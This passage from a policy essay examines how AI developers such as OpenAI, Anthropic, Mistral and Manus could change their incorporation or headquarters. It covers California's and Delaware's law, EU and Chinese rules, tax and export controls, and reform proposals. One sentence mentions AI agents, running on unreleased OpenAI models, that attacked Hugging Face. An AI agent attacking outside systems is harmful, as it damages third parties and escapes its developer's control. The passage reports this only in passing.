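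These exceptions are broad. The Foundation's directors could decide that a move would help AGI benefit humanity, perhaps because another state offered cheaper electricity for training. The PBC's directors may consider stockholders' interests on matters other than safety, so they could also cite lower taxes. To enforce the promise, Attorney General Rob Bonta would have to persuade a judge that the directors' duties did not justify leaving, and judges seldom overrule directors on such questions.

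The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either headquarters, but he can't veto the move. He might not get the notice, because the memorandum doesn't list a change of headquarters among the PBC decisions that need the Foundation's approval. If the PBC's board moved the PBC's headquarters, the Foundation could claim that its consent wasn't required.

The memorandum doesn't define a headquarters either. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in 2021, then opened a "global engineering headquarters" in Palo Alto in 2023. OpenAI could keep its executives in San Francisco while hiring most of its new researchers elsewhere. The memorandum mentions more hiring and office space in California, but only in its introductory recitals, which usually create no obligation.

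Seven weeks before OpenAI signed, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. According to Outlook Business, the executives feared losing about $19 billion in funding that depended on the restructuring. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes the company's reply that it was proud to be in California and had "no plans to leave". The report and the reply could both be true, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

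Leaving California would have been a poor legal defense for OpenAI, because the state's charity law doesn't depend on where a nonprofit has its headquarters, and Bonta could have sued long before the company finished moving. The threat to leave would have worked better as political pressure, since, according to the memorandum, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs in California and adds more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy.

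### What California would lose

A company's headquarters helps determine where people can sue it. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker Daimler in California over a subsidiary's alleged conduct in Argentina. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the suit. If a claim has nothing to do with a state, that state's courts can ordinarily hear it only if the company is incorporated or has its main place of business there.

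A Canadian harmed by ChatGPT in Canada can therefore sue OpenAI in California today. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Texas, that person would probably have to sue in Texas, Delaware or Canada. Californians could still sue in California, because a company that serves a state's residents can generally be sued there for injuring them.

Employment law depends more on where people work than on where the company has its headquarters. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. If OpenAI moved its research lab to Texas, researchers who didn't want to go could immediately take jobs at Anthropic, so moving a lab is much riskier than moving a head office.

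Location matters most for models that a company hasn't released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. A state that hosts the company's researchers or computers can claim authority over how the company tests such models, even if nobody there buys one. If the company has only customers in a state, that state would usually have to wait until the company released the model or caused harm there.

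### California's attempt to govern Delaware companies

California has tried since the 1970s to apply parts of its own corporate law to companies from elsewhere that are Californian in all but name. Allen Matkins quotes former Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who called them "pseudoforeign corporations". Under section 2115 of the state's Corporations Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, a company must meet two tests:

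- The shares of its property, payroll and sales that are in California average more than 50 percent.
- Holders with California addresses in the company's records own more than half of its voting securities.

The company must then follow California's rules on matters such as electing directors and approving mergers. One is cumulative voting, which lets stockholders give all their votes to a single candidate. On a nine-member board, an investor with slightly more than 10 percent of the votes could fill one seat. The statute therefore mainly protects minority investors, who may have no interest in AI safety.

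A developer can fall outside section 2115 without moving any employees. Suppose it has 60 percent of its property, 85 percent of its payroll and 12 percent of its sales in California. The average of the three is 52 percent, so it meets the first test. If it then builds a large data center in Texas and its California property falls to 30 percent of the total, the average drops to 42 percent.

Many developers are exempt anyway. *Exceptions To Section 2115* lists companies with securities on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, and nonprofits from other states. Alphabet, Meta, the OpenAI Foundation and, since November, Anthropic all appear to be exempt. OpenAI Group is still private, but it may fail the second test because Microsoft and many of its other investors are outside California.

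Delaware's Supreme Court refused to apply section 2115 in *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005). Examen was a Delaware corporation that worked mainly in California and had agreed to a merger. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm that owned 83 percent of Examen's preferred stock, opposed the deal. It could have blocked the merger under California law, which would have given the preferred stockholders a separate vote, but not under Delaware law, which had all the stockholders vote together.

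The court applied Delaware law and held that the U.S. Constitution required it to. The U.S. Supreme Court has never held this, so California's courts don't have to agree. In *Wilson v. Louisiana-Pacific Resources* (1982), a California appeals court applied the state's cumulative voting rule to a Utah corporation.

More recent California rulings have respected the law of the place of incorporation:

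- *Vaughn v. LJ International* (2009) applied the law of the British Virgin Islands to a derivative suit. The shareholder needed permission from a court there and didn't have it.
- *Greb v. Diamond International* (2013) concerned people who sued a Delaware company over asbestos more than three years after it had dissolved. Delaware law barred the suit, and California's Supreme Court held that the state's more generous statute covered only California corporations.
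- *EpicentRx v. Superior Court* (2025) concerned a Delaware company based in California whose charter sent stockholders' suits to Delaware. A stockholder objected that Delaware's Court of Chancery has no juries. California's Supreme Court held that this was not enough to invalidate the clause.

*Greb* is an unusual case in which outsiders lost a personal injury claim partly because of the company's domicile. Most people harmed by AI would face this problem only if the developer had dissolved.

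*EpicentRx* matters more for section 2115, because a developer whose charter requires stockholders to sue in Delaware can usually have the dispute heard by judges who must follow *VantagePoint*. None of these three rulings struck the statute down.

### Europe's real seat rule

Some European countries have traditionally applied the law of a company's real seat, the place where its managers actually run it. Under a strict version of this rule, a company can't choose foreign corporate law without moving its management abroad.

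EU law has greatly weakened the rule for companies formed in member states. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in England, where it did no business, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. Danish officials refused to register its branch in Denmark. The European Court of Justice ruled against the officials because EU companies have a right to establish themselves in other member states.

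A Dutch law similar to section 2115 imposed Dutch capital rules on foreign companies that did nearly all their business in the Netherlands. The court rejected those rules in *Inspire Art* (2003).

*Polbud* (2017) extended the right to existing companies. A Polish company wanted to become a Luxembourg one without necessarily moving its business, and Poland insisted that it first go into liquidation. The court held that Poland couldn't demand this.

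Mistral has a French charter and runs its business from Paris, so French law governs it under either approach. If its owners preferred Dutch company law, they could convert it into a Dutch company under *Polbud* and leave its researchers in Paris. A 2019 EU directive sets the procedure, which includes protections for employees, creditors and minority shareholders. The authorities can refuse a conversion meant for fraud or abuse.

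Dutch law would then govern the duties of Mistral's directors. France would still regulate its French employees and could tax the business it ran from Paris. If Mistral also moved its management and models to Amsterdam, France could tax the increase in their value up to the day they left. EU law requires member states to have such an exit tax, though a company moving within the EU can generally pay it over five years.

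None of these rulings would help Mistral become a Delaware corporation. Its owners would probably have to exchange their shares for shares in a new American parent. France reviews foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI, so the economy minister might have to approve the exchange.

### Taking an American developer abroad

Suppose OpenAI Group's owners exchange their shares for shares in a new Irish parent, and the staff stay in San Francisco. Irish law would govern the parent's directors. American law would still govern most of what the staff do, and the United States would probably tax the parent as an American company.

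Companies once used such exchanges, called inversions, to cut their tax bills. Under a law Congress passed in 2004, the new foreign parent counts as American for tax purposes if the old owners end up with at least 80 percent of it. The main exception is for a group that has at least a quarter of its staff, assets and income in the new country.

OpenAI could bring its old owners' share below 80 percent by merging with a foreign company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the partner would have to be worth more than $213 billion. Some tax penalties would still apply unless the share fell below 60 percent, which would take a partner worth more than $568 billion. Very few foreign companies are that large.

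If the parent counted as foreign, OpenAI's employees could also face large tax bills without having received any cash. When American stockholders receive more than half of a foreign parent, they generally owe tax as if they had sold their shares.

A merger that gave foreigners control would need to pass review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases for national security risks. The president can block a deal on its advice. OpenAI would therefore need a foreign partner large enough to change its tax status but acceptable to the American government.

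Export controls could also stop OpenAI from taking its technology abroad. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. It announced in May that it would drop the rule, but it could write another if a leading developer tried to leave the country.

The same department controls access to chips, and its rules expressly depend on where a company is headquartered. Regulations from 2023 require sellers to get a license to supply the most advanced AI chips to any company that has its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the chips go to another country. A developer that moved to Ireland would avoid this restriction, but one that moved to the United Arab Emirates would need American licenses for the chips it installed there.

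Unless OpenAI also replaced its American data centers, the United States could still seize equipment, inspect records or cut off access.

### How China undid the sale of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it presented itself as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) explains in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* that a company in Singapore can raise money from foreign investors more easily.

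That December, Meta, an American company, bought Manus, which was Singaporean on paper, for more than $2 billion. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) report in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* that Meta promised to end Chinese ownership and close the company's Chinese operations. Meta said most of Manus's employees were by then in Singapore.

China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January 2026. In March, according to news reports cited by The Korea Times (2026), China barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement and told everyone involved to withdraw.

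The commission gave no reasons. China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) reports that regulators objected to the company's move to Singapore without Chinese approval. Critics call such a move "Singapore-washing" when the company keeps its working ties to China. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, thinks the case shows that China will no longer tolerate companies avoiding its rules in this way.

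Meta maintained the deal was lawful but didn't fight the order. In August, Tencent and other early shareholders bought Manus back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Manus told its users that it would have to delete some of the data they had created since Meta's purchase.

Manus is now independent again. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Manus raised more than $500 million in October from investors including Tencent and the Chinese firm Boyu Capital. Manus was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong listing. Before Meta's purchase, its parent was a Singapore company, but 可's *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (2026) identifies the parent that announced the funding as a Beijing company. Manus may therefore be returning to Chinese corporate law as well as to Chinese owners.

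China's power over the sale came from people and technology that had been in China, and perhaps also from the billions of dollars a year that Meta earns from Chinese advertisers. Singapore's company law gave China no power over the sale. Manus mostly built its agent on Western companies' models, so a Chinese developer of frontier models would probably find it even harder to leave.

China has since made its rules more explicit. Cheng (2026) reports in *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* that since July companies have needed approval to transfer export-controlled technology or related data abroad. The United States could also use export controls against a departing developer, but it has nothing quite like a ban on founders leaving the country while officials review a sale.

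### Cayman companies under pressure from Beijing

China has also started pushing companies to change their place of incorporation. Many Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, have parent companies in the Cayman Islands. The parent raises money from foreigners, while the staff and assets stay in China.

Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in industries such as internet services, so the Cayman parent often controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of owning it. Lawyers call this a variable interest entity (VIE). Cayman law governs the rights of the parent's shareholders, but those rights are worth little if a Chinese court won't enforce the contracts.

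Chinese companies must register with the country's securities regulator before they list abroad or in Hong Kong. The regulator uses this step to discourage offshore structures. Caixin Global's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reports that only 28 of 470 filings in about three years involved variable interest entities (VIEs).

StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer with state investors, began unwinding its offshore structure in the spring of 2026. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, took longer to decide. It had raised $2.2 billion offshore and would have to renegotiate its investors' rights. In May it told shareholders that it would also dismantle its Cayman structure, after Beijing made clear that an exemption was unlikely, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*.

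Caixin Global's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) reports that such a change takes six to 12 months and can trigger taxes of 10 to 20 percent. Once the change is complete, Chinese law will govern relations between Moonshot's directors and shareholders.

California can regulate OpenAI's offices, but it does not control stock listings, so it could not use them to make the company adopt a California charter.

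### Laws that follow the product

A developer that reincorporates or moves its headquarters is still subject to laws that depend on where it sells. For example, the EU's AI Act requires general-purpose model developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the rules on these models.

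A country can also act quickly against a product without having any say in the developer's charter. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information about their data and a way to object to its use in training.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the models it trains, not by where it is based. If Anthropic moved its headquarters to Texas but kept serving Californians, it would have a weak argument that the move alone ended its duties. The U.S. Supreme Court gave states considerable room for such laws in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

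A move might do more to weaken SB 53's rules on the internal use of models. A developer that trained and tested a model entirely in Texas could argue that California had no authority over the model before its release. *Ross* concerned products sold in California, so it wouldn't clearly apply to an unreleased model.

Enforcement also gets harder when a company has no local assets. If a developer without European offices refused to pay a fine, the EU might have to block its sales. That would hurt a company with many European customers, but not one that had already decided to leave the European market.

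### Which moves are cheap

The table assumes an American developer with a Delaware charter and most of its staff in California. The costs are rough judgments.

| Move | Main legal effect | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reincorporate in another American state | Replaces Delaware's rules on directors and stockholders | Low | Votes, vetoes and sometimes payments to dissenting stockholders |
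| Move the executives to another state | Ends California's jurisdiction over lawsuits unrelated to the state | Low to moderate | For OpenAI, its promise to California |
| Move the researchers to another state | Weakens California's authority over unreleased models and takes staff out of its employment law | High | Researchers who would rather join a rival |
| Reincorporate abroad and leave the staff in place | Replaces American corporate law, but usually not American taxes | Moderate to high | Tax rules and stockholders' approval |
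| Move the whole business abroad | Removes most American authority except over sales, exports and any remaining assets | Very high | Staff, data centers, taxes, chips and national security controls |
| Stop selling in a market | Escapes most of that market's product rules | The revenue from that market | Competitors who stay |

A developer can change its state of incorporation more easily than it can escape the governments that regulate AI models directly, but that change mostly affects stockholders. If it dislikes Delaware's rules on directors, it can leave within weeks if its stockholders agree. To escape SB 53 completely, it would probably have to stop serving California, where more than a tenth of Americans live, and move any research it does there elsewhere.

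## Whether chartering states would tighten the rules

Delaware could make its corporate law much stricter for AI developers. But about a third of its revenue comes from companies that could reincorporate in another state, and in 2025 it loosened its law to keep them. Nevada and Texas have loosened theirs further. Any serious tightening would probably have to come from Congress, or from Delaware acting to head off federal legislation.

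### What Delaware earns from charters

Delaware collected $2.05 billion from business entities in fiscal year 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. That is roughly $2,000 per resident. Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news outlet, reports that this money lets the state do without a sales tax. Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026) adds indirect income, such as unclaimed property and taxes on lawyers' earnings, for a total of nearly $3 billion.

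No single company matters much to this income, because the annual tax is capped at $250,000 per company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta together pay at most $1 million a year, or about 0.05 percent of the total. Delaware could easily afford to lose all four, but not the thousands of other companies that might follow if they decided its law had become hostile.

The income has also nearly stopped growing. DEFAC's *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026), from the state's forecasting council, puts the corporate franchise tax at $1.338 billion in fiscal 2026 and $1.344 billion in each of the next two years. Spotlight Delaware reported that Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called such flat revenue during a strong stock market "totally unprecedented". Governor Matt Meyer had earlier dismissed a council member who complained about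 a lack of data on the industry.

Delaware raised its fees and taxes by passing a bill in May 2026. Delaware House Democrats' *Harris Introduces Legislation to Modernize Delaware's Corporate Fee Structure* (2026) put the bill's expected revenue at about $152 million. The council then raised its forecast for limited liability companies and partnerships by $138 million, but its forecast for the corporate franchise tax by only $6 million. Legislators seem to have spared the corporations whose departures get news coverage.

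Famous companies also bring prestige to the states that charter them. When OpenAI reached its agreement with Delaware's attorney general, Governor Meyer said he was "proud that OpenAI will continue to call Delaware home" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025).

### Do states compete by being lax?

In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chairman of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, made the classic argument that a state that wants incorporation fees will write laws that favor managers over stockholders, because managers largely decide where a company incorporates. Cary called this a race for the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

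Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and easier for someone to take it over. Managers therefore have reason to choose a state whose law investors like. Roberta Romano supported this view in *Law as a Product* (1985), finding that share prices tended to rise around the time companies reincorporated. In her account, Delaware's dependence on charter fees reassures companies, because the state would risk losing that income if it let its law deteriorate.

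Later evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the difference had disappeared by the late 1990s.

Mark Roe argued in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that Delaware's main rival has always been the federal government, not another state. Congress can take over any part of corporate law, as it did in 2002 when it set new rules for boards' audit committees after Enron collapsed. Delaware therefore has to stay within limits that the federal government will tolerate.

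Whether Cary or Winter is right matters little for AI safety, because they disagreed about whether competition between states favors managers or stockholders, and neither gave a reason to think it would favor people outside the company. Most investors won't reward a state for making a developer delay a profitable model to protect strangers. Roe's theory is more hopeful, since Delaware might tighten its law if it thought Congress was about to act.

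### The Musk pay case

The recent test of Delaware's independence began when Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, challenged Elon Musk's 2018 pay package, initially valued at around $56 billion. O'Connell (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*, explains that the Court of Chancery canceled the package in 2024. The court found that Musk controlled Tesla, although he held only about 22 percent of the stock, so he had to prove that the package was entirely fair, and he couldn't.

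Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware too.

In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's Tesla pay package without deciding whether the pay was fair. Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (2025) explains that the justices thought it "inequitable" to leave Musk unpaid for six years of work that nobody could undo. The plaintiff, Tornetta, won $1 in damages, and the court cut his lawyers' $345 million fee, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025).

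### SB 21 and the ruling that upheld it

Delaware's legislature had acted months before that decision. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about the dating company Match, that a controlling stockholder who made a deal with its own company needed approval from both independent directors and the remaining stockholders to get the protection of the business judgment rule. SB 21, which Meyer signed in March 2025, made either approval enough unless the controller is taking the company private.

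SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controller. A stockholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the power to choose most of the board now counts as a controller only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial power. Musk's 22 percent would fall short, so a stockholder who brought Tornetta's case today would probably lose at the first step. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust seem to count as controllers, because each can choose most of its company's board.

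Potter Anderson, a law firm that helped defend SB 21 for the state, reports that officials wanted to keep Delaware's lead and protect "associated franchise revenues". This clearly supports Cary's account of why states change their law, though Winter could answer that many investors also dislike expensive lawsuits.

Six weeks after SB 21 became law, Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, challenged it. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid when it bought an asset tied to an Idaho wind project from its majority owner for $117 million. He also argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally took away part of the Court of Chancery's power to do justice between stockholders and those who control a company.

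In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21. It agreed that the legislature can't remove the Court of Chancery's historic jurisdiction without providing an adequate remedy elsewhere. But the Court of Chancery can still hear claims like Rutledge's and decide whether a deal meets SB 21's conditions. The legislature had only changed the rules that judges apply, as it had often done before.

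The same reasoning would protect a stricter law. If the legislature can narrow directors' and controllers' duties, it can presumably also require the directors of AI developers to put safety first.

Politics is a bigger obstacle, because Delaware's constitution requires two-thirds of all the members of each house to approve changes to the general corporation law. Eight of the state's 21 senators can therefore block a change. SB 21 passed the Senate 20 to 0 and the House 32 to 7, but a bill that companies opposed would struggle to win that much support.

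### What Texas and Nevada offer

Texas also rewrote its law in 2025, when SB 29 put the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. To win against a director, a stockholder must generally prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The law also lets companies set a minimum stake for derivative suits, as Tesla did, and rule out jury trials. Texas had opened a specialized business court in 2024.

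Nevada already protected directors from most claims for damages. In 2025 it also limited the duties of controlling stockholders, who are now liable mainly for using undue influence to make directors or officers breach their own duties.

Investors have accepted some of these terms without a controlling stockholder forcing them to. ExxonMobil's largest holder, Vanguard, had only 9 percent of the votes, yet holders of 71 percent of the shares backed the company's 2026 move from New Jersey to Texas. Walter (2026) notes in *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas* that ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise investors on how to vote, had opposed the move because it would make suing harder.

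A company that moves its charter to a state with friendlier law is still exposed to that state's voters. Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, in November 2026. *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg column in Newsday, predicts that the tech leaders who want insiders to "call all the shots" will be weakened. But Hinojosa can't repeal SB 29 without the legislature.

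### How many companies have left

Few large companies have moved their incorporation out of Delaware so far. In *DExit Trends*, Jetley and Mulford count 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, and five that moved in. About 3,600 companies of that size have their headquarters in the United States, though many were never Delaware corporations.

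Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, including Dell, which was worth $258 billion. At six of the twelve, one holder had more than a third of the votes. Foley similarly finds that most companies proposing to leave have been technology businesses run by their founders or a controlling stockholder. Stockholders sometimes refuse, as when Archer Aviation's proposal to move to Texas won only 31 percent.

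New listings give a less certain picture:

| Share of U.S. IPOs that chose Delaware | Figure |
|---|---|
| 2025, companies above $250 million (Jetley and Mulford) | 77 percent |
| 2025, the state's own figure | nearly 70 percent |
| 2025, the investment bank Houlihan Lokey | just under 62 percent |
| First half of 2026, companies above $250 million (Jetley and Mulford) | 87 percent |
| The same companies, weighted by market value | 7 percent |

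*DExit* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports the Houlihan Lokey figure. The counts probably differ because they include different companies. The last figure is low because SpaceX listed in June as a Texas corporation worth $1.77 trillion. Anthropic's listing in November as a Delaware corporation worth about $1.5 trillion should reverse much of that effect for the full year.

Delaware also has a strong hold on startups. Its secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the forecasting council that the standard forms venture capital firms use "still require Delaware law". She credited SB 21 with calming other companies. Some businesses move to Delaware from other states. Glass Lewis' *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* cites TuHura Biosciences, which left Nevada because courts have interpreted Delaware's law more extensively.

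Delaware changed an important part of its law in response to a fairly small loss, so it is unlikely to adopt rules that technology companies dislike on its own initiative. But it could tighten rules more easily for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Meta, because the OpenAI Foundation and the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust may be able to block a move to another state.

### Measurable goals and outside audits

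Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, wants states to impose much stricter requirements on public benefit corporations (PBCs). *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (Marquis 2025) argues that a PBC should have to commit to specific goals with deadlines, such as making its models safer or its training less polluting. Independent experts would audit its progress every year, and the company would publish the results. Marquis also wants each company to have a chief ethics officer with the authority to halt a product.

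This would make the mission easier to check, because an auditor can tell whether a company ran a particular test before a release.

Stricter rules for PBCs are weak because no company has to be one. Marquis uses xAI as an example of the PBC form failing, but xAI had given up its PBC status more than a year before he wrote. According to Variant, xAI never published the report that Nevada required. The stricter reporting rule achieved nothing in this case because no one enforced it before xAI gave up that status.

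Companies would also choose goals they expected to meet. A legislature could write the goals itself, but it would then be regulating AI and would need to update them as models changed.

Delaware could go further and require every frontier developer to be a PBC or to have an independent body like Anthropic's trust. Weiss sets two conditions for such a policy: the structure must change what companies do, and it must not deprive them of so much capital and talent that society loses more than it gains. He doubts that existing structures meet either condition. A new developer could also avoid a Delaware mandate by incorporating in Texas.

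Still, Delaware wouldn't risk much money by tightening the PBC statute alone. Only nineteen PBCs traded on U.S. markets in 2024, and even if all of them were Delaware companies that paid the maximum tax, they would contribute less than $5 million a year. More likely, the state hasn't acted because few influential people want the change. Amendments usually start with a committee of the state's corporate lawyers, whose clients are mostly companies and investors.

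### Letting outsiders enforce the mission

Marquis also complains that people harmed by AI have no practical way to hold a PBC to its purpose, but he doesn't propose a right to sue. A legislature could give that right to the public or to the attorney general.

A single public enforcer would avoid the contradictory demands that lawsuits by members of the public would invite. Britain has had one since 2005 for its community interest companies, which are businesses with a social purpose. The regulator can sue in a company's name and replace its directors. Britain also limits the dividends these companies can pay, which would deter a frontier developer's investors. Delaware could copy the regulator without the limit.

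An elected enforcer may put local voters first. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey tried to sell the chocolate maker. Variant notes that Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale. He was running for governor at the time, and people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. The trust gave up the sale. California's attorney general likewise used his power over OpenAI to get a promise that it would stay in the state.

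Delaware's attorney general would also need people who understand AI. The office hired outside lawyers and bankers for its one-time review of OpenAI's restructuring, but a developer makes safety decisions every week.

### Making the form harder to leave

Delaware has made it much easier to become or stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC) since 2013, when holders of 90 percent of a company's stock had to approve its becoming one.

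A chartering state could restore a high voting threshold, but the statute would need to cover conversions, mergers and large asset sales as well as charter amendments. The advertising company The Trade Desk had a charter that required a two-thirds vote for certain amendments. Variant describes a 2024 ruling that let the company move to Nevada on a simple majority because the clause didn't mention conversions.

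The state could also require its own consent, as many states do when a nonprofit hospital becomes a for-profit company. This would give its attorney general the kind of power over a PBC that charity law gave two attorneys general over OpenAI.

Such a rule could bind existing companies. The U.S. Supreme Court held in the *Dartmouth College* case (1819) that a charter is a contract a state can't rewrite at will, but Delaware's corporate code reserves the state's power to change the law for companies already chartered there. Developers would probably learn of the bill and reincorporate elsewhere before it passed, unless it took effect immediately or their own charters stopped them.

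Even if a company could never leave its corporate form, its owners could turn it into an empty shell. They could set up a second company in Texas and have it hire the researchers and train the next model.

### Revoking a charter

Section 284 of Delaware's corporate code already lets the Court of Chancery end a corporation's existence by revoking its charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers when the attorney general asks. Attorneys general hardly ever try this against a large business. After the Massey mine explosion, advocacy groups asked Delaware's attorney general to revoke the company's charter, but Massey kept it.

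Courts are reluctant too. New York's attorney general sued in 2020 to dissolve the National Rifle Association, alleging that its executives had misused its money. A judge rejected dissolution in 2022, partly because the alleged harm fell more on the association and its members than on the public.

States used their power to revoke charters more boldly in the nineteenth century, with disappointing results. In 1890 New York's highest court revoked the charter of a sugar refiner that had joined the Sugar Trust, a monopoly. The trust reorganized as a New Jersey corporation the following year.

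Revoking an AI developer's charter could even make its models more dangerous. The company would have to wind up its business and sell its assets, and the highest bidder for OpenAI's models might have no safety committee. Revocation would be more useful as a threat, but OpenAI is unlikely to believe a threat that would wipe out the OpenAI Foundation's charitable assets. A court order suspending one activity, such as testing agents without proper containment, would be much easier to justify.

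### A federal charter

A federal charter would stop American companies from shopping among states. Frazier has proposed one for frontier developers, and the most detailed model is the Accountable Capitalism Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in 2018. It has not become law. Companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would need a charter from a new office in the Commerce Department, which would require that:

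- directors consider employees, customers and communities as well as stockholders
- employees elect at least 40 percent of the board
- 75 percent of both directors and stockholders approve any political spending.

The office could revoke the charter of a company that repeatedly and egregiously broke the law, if a state attorney general requested it.

The bill would need changes to work for AI. Its revenue threshold would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but could miss a developer that trains a powerful model without selling it, such as Safe Superintelligence. California's SB 53 partly avoids this problem by also basing coverage on the computing power used in training. The bill's requirement that directors consider several groups has the same weakness as a PBC's duty to balance, because directors can consider the public and still choose profit.

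Employee directors might not help much either. Many of the OpenAI employees who forced the board to take Altman back had a lot of money at stake, and workers at other developers have similar reasons to want fast growth.

A more serious danger is that the federal government would gain power over companies that resist it. If Anthropic had needed a federal charter when it resisted the Department of Defense, officials could have threatened to revoke it. A federal licensing system would need an independent agency and strict grounds for revocation, and even these might not protect a company from a determined president.

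A federal charter would be the hardest of the proposals to escape, because a developer would have to leave the country or stay below the threshold, but Congress has shown little sign of passing it. Marquis turned to the states because he had given up on federal oversight under President Trump.

### Preemption and the Constitution

Legislators have occasionally tried to regulate the legal form of AI companies. In 2025, California Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced AB 501, which would have stopped AI nonprofits such as OpenAI from becoming for-profit companies. That April she replaced the bill's entire text with provisions about aircraft liens. Delaware was more welcoming to AI companies. Its legislature told a state commission the same year to design a program for companies to test AI agents under relaxed rules.

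Bills that single out AI are also easier for Congress to override. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, with an exception for many laws that treat AI like other technology. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A similar ban would probably block a Delaware statute on frontier developers but not a stricter rule for all PBCs. But a general rule would also bind egg producers and software firms, which would lobby against it.

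| Proposal | How a developer could avoid it | Effect of a ban on state AI laws | Main constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals and audits | Drop PBC status or never adopt it | Probably none, if the rule covers every PBC | Free speech, if the state makes a company publish opinions on disputed risks |
| Suits by the public or an attorney general | Drop PBC status or reincorporate | Probably none, if the rule covers every PBC | Low in state courts, which can hear cases that federal courts can't |
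| High vote or state consent to leave | Start elsewhere, or move the work to another company | Probably none, if the rule covers every PBC | Interstate commerce, if the state blocks sales of shares |
| Charter revocation | Reincorporate before the state sues | None, because section 284 covers every corporation | Due process |
| Federal charter | Leave the country or stay below the threshold | None, because Congress would make the rule | Due process, if the government revokes a charter |

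The Constitution gives Delaware broad freedom to regulate corporations as long as it regulates only its own, as Indiana did in *CTS*. Delaware would have less freedom to stop stockholders from selling to outsiders, as the Illinois law struck down in *MITE* did. Requiring disclosure is also legally risky. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

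### One small state and the world's users

If Delaware did tighten its law, 14 senators and 28 representatives, elected by about a million people, could change how companies build AI for users in India or Brazil, who have no vote in Delaware. Cary objected in 1974 to letting "a pygmy among the 50 states" set national corporate policy. The objection is stronger when the policy affects the whole world and the state earns money from the companies it governs.

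The usual reply is that someone already sets these terms. Delaware's legislators decided in 2013, also without consulting users in India, that a PBC's directors owe no duty to the people their company affects. If Delaware does nothing, the decisions pass to the developers' directors and founders, who answer to even fewer people. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, writes that society, "not those business entities", must decide how far companies can use AI.

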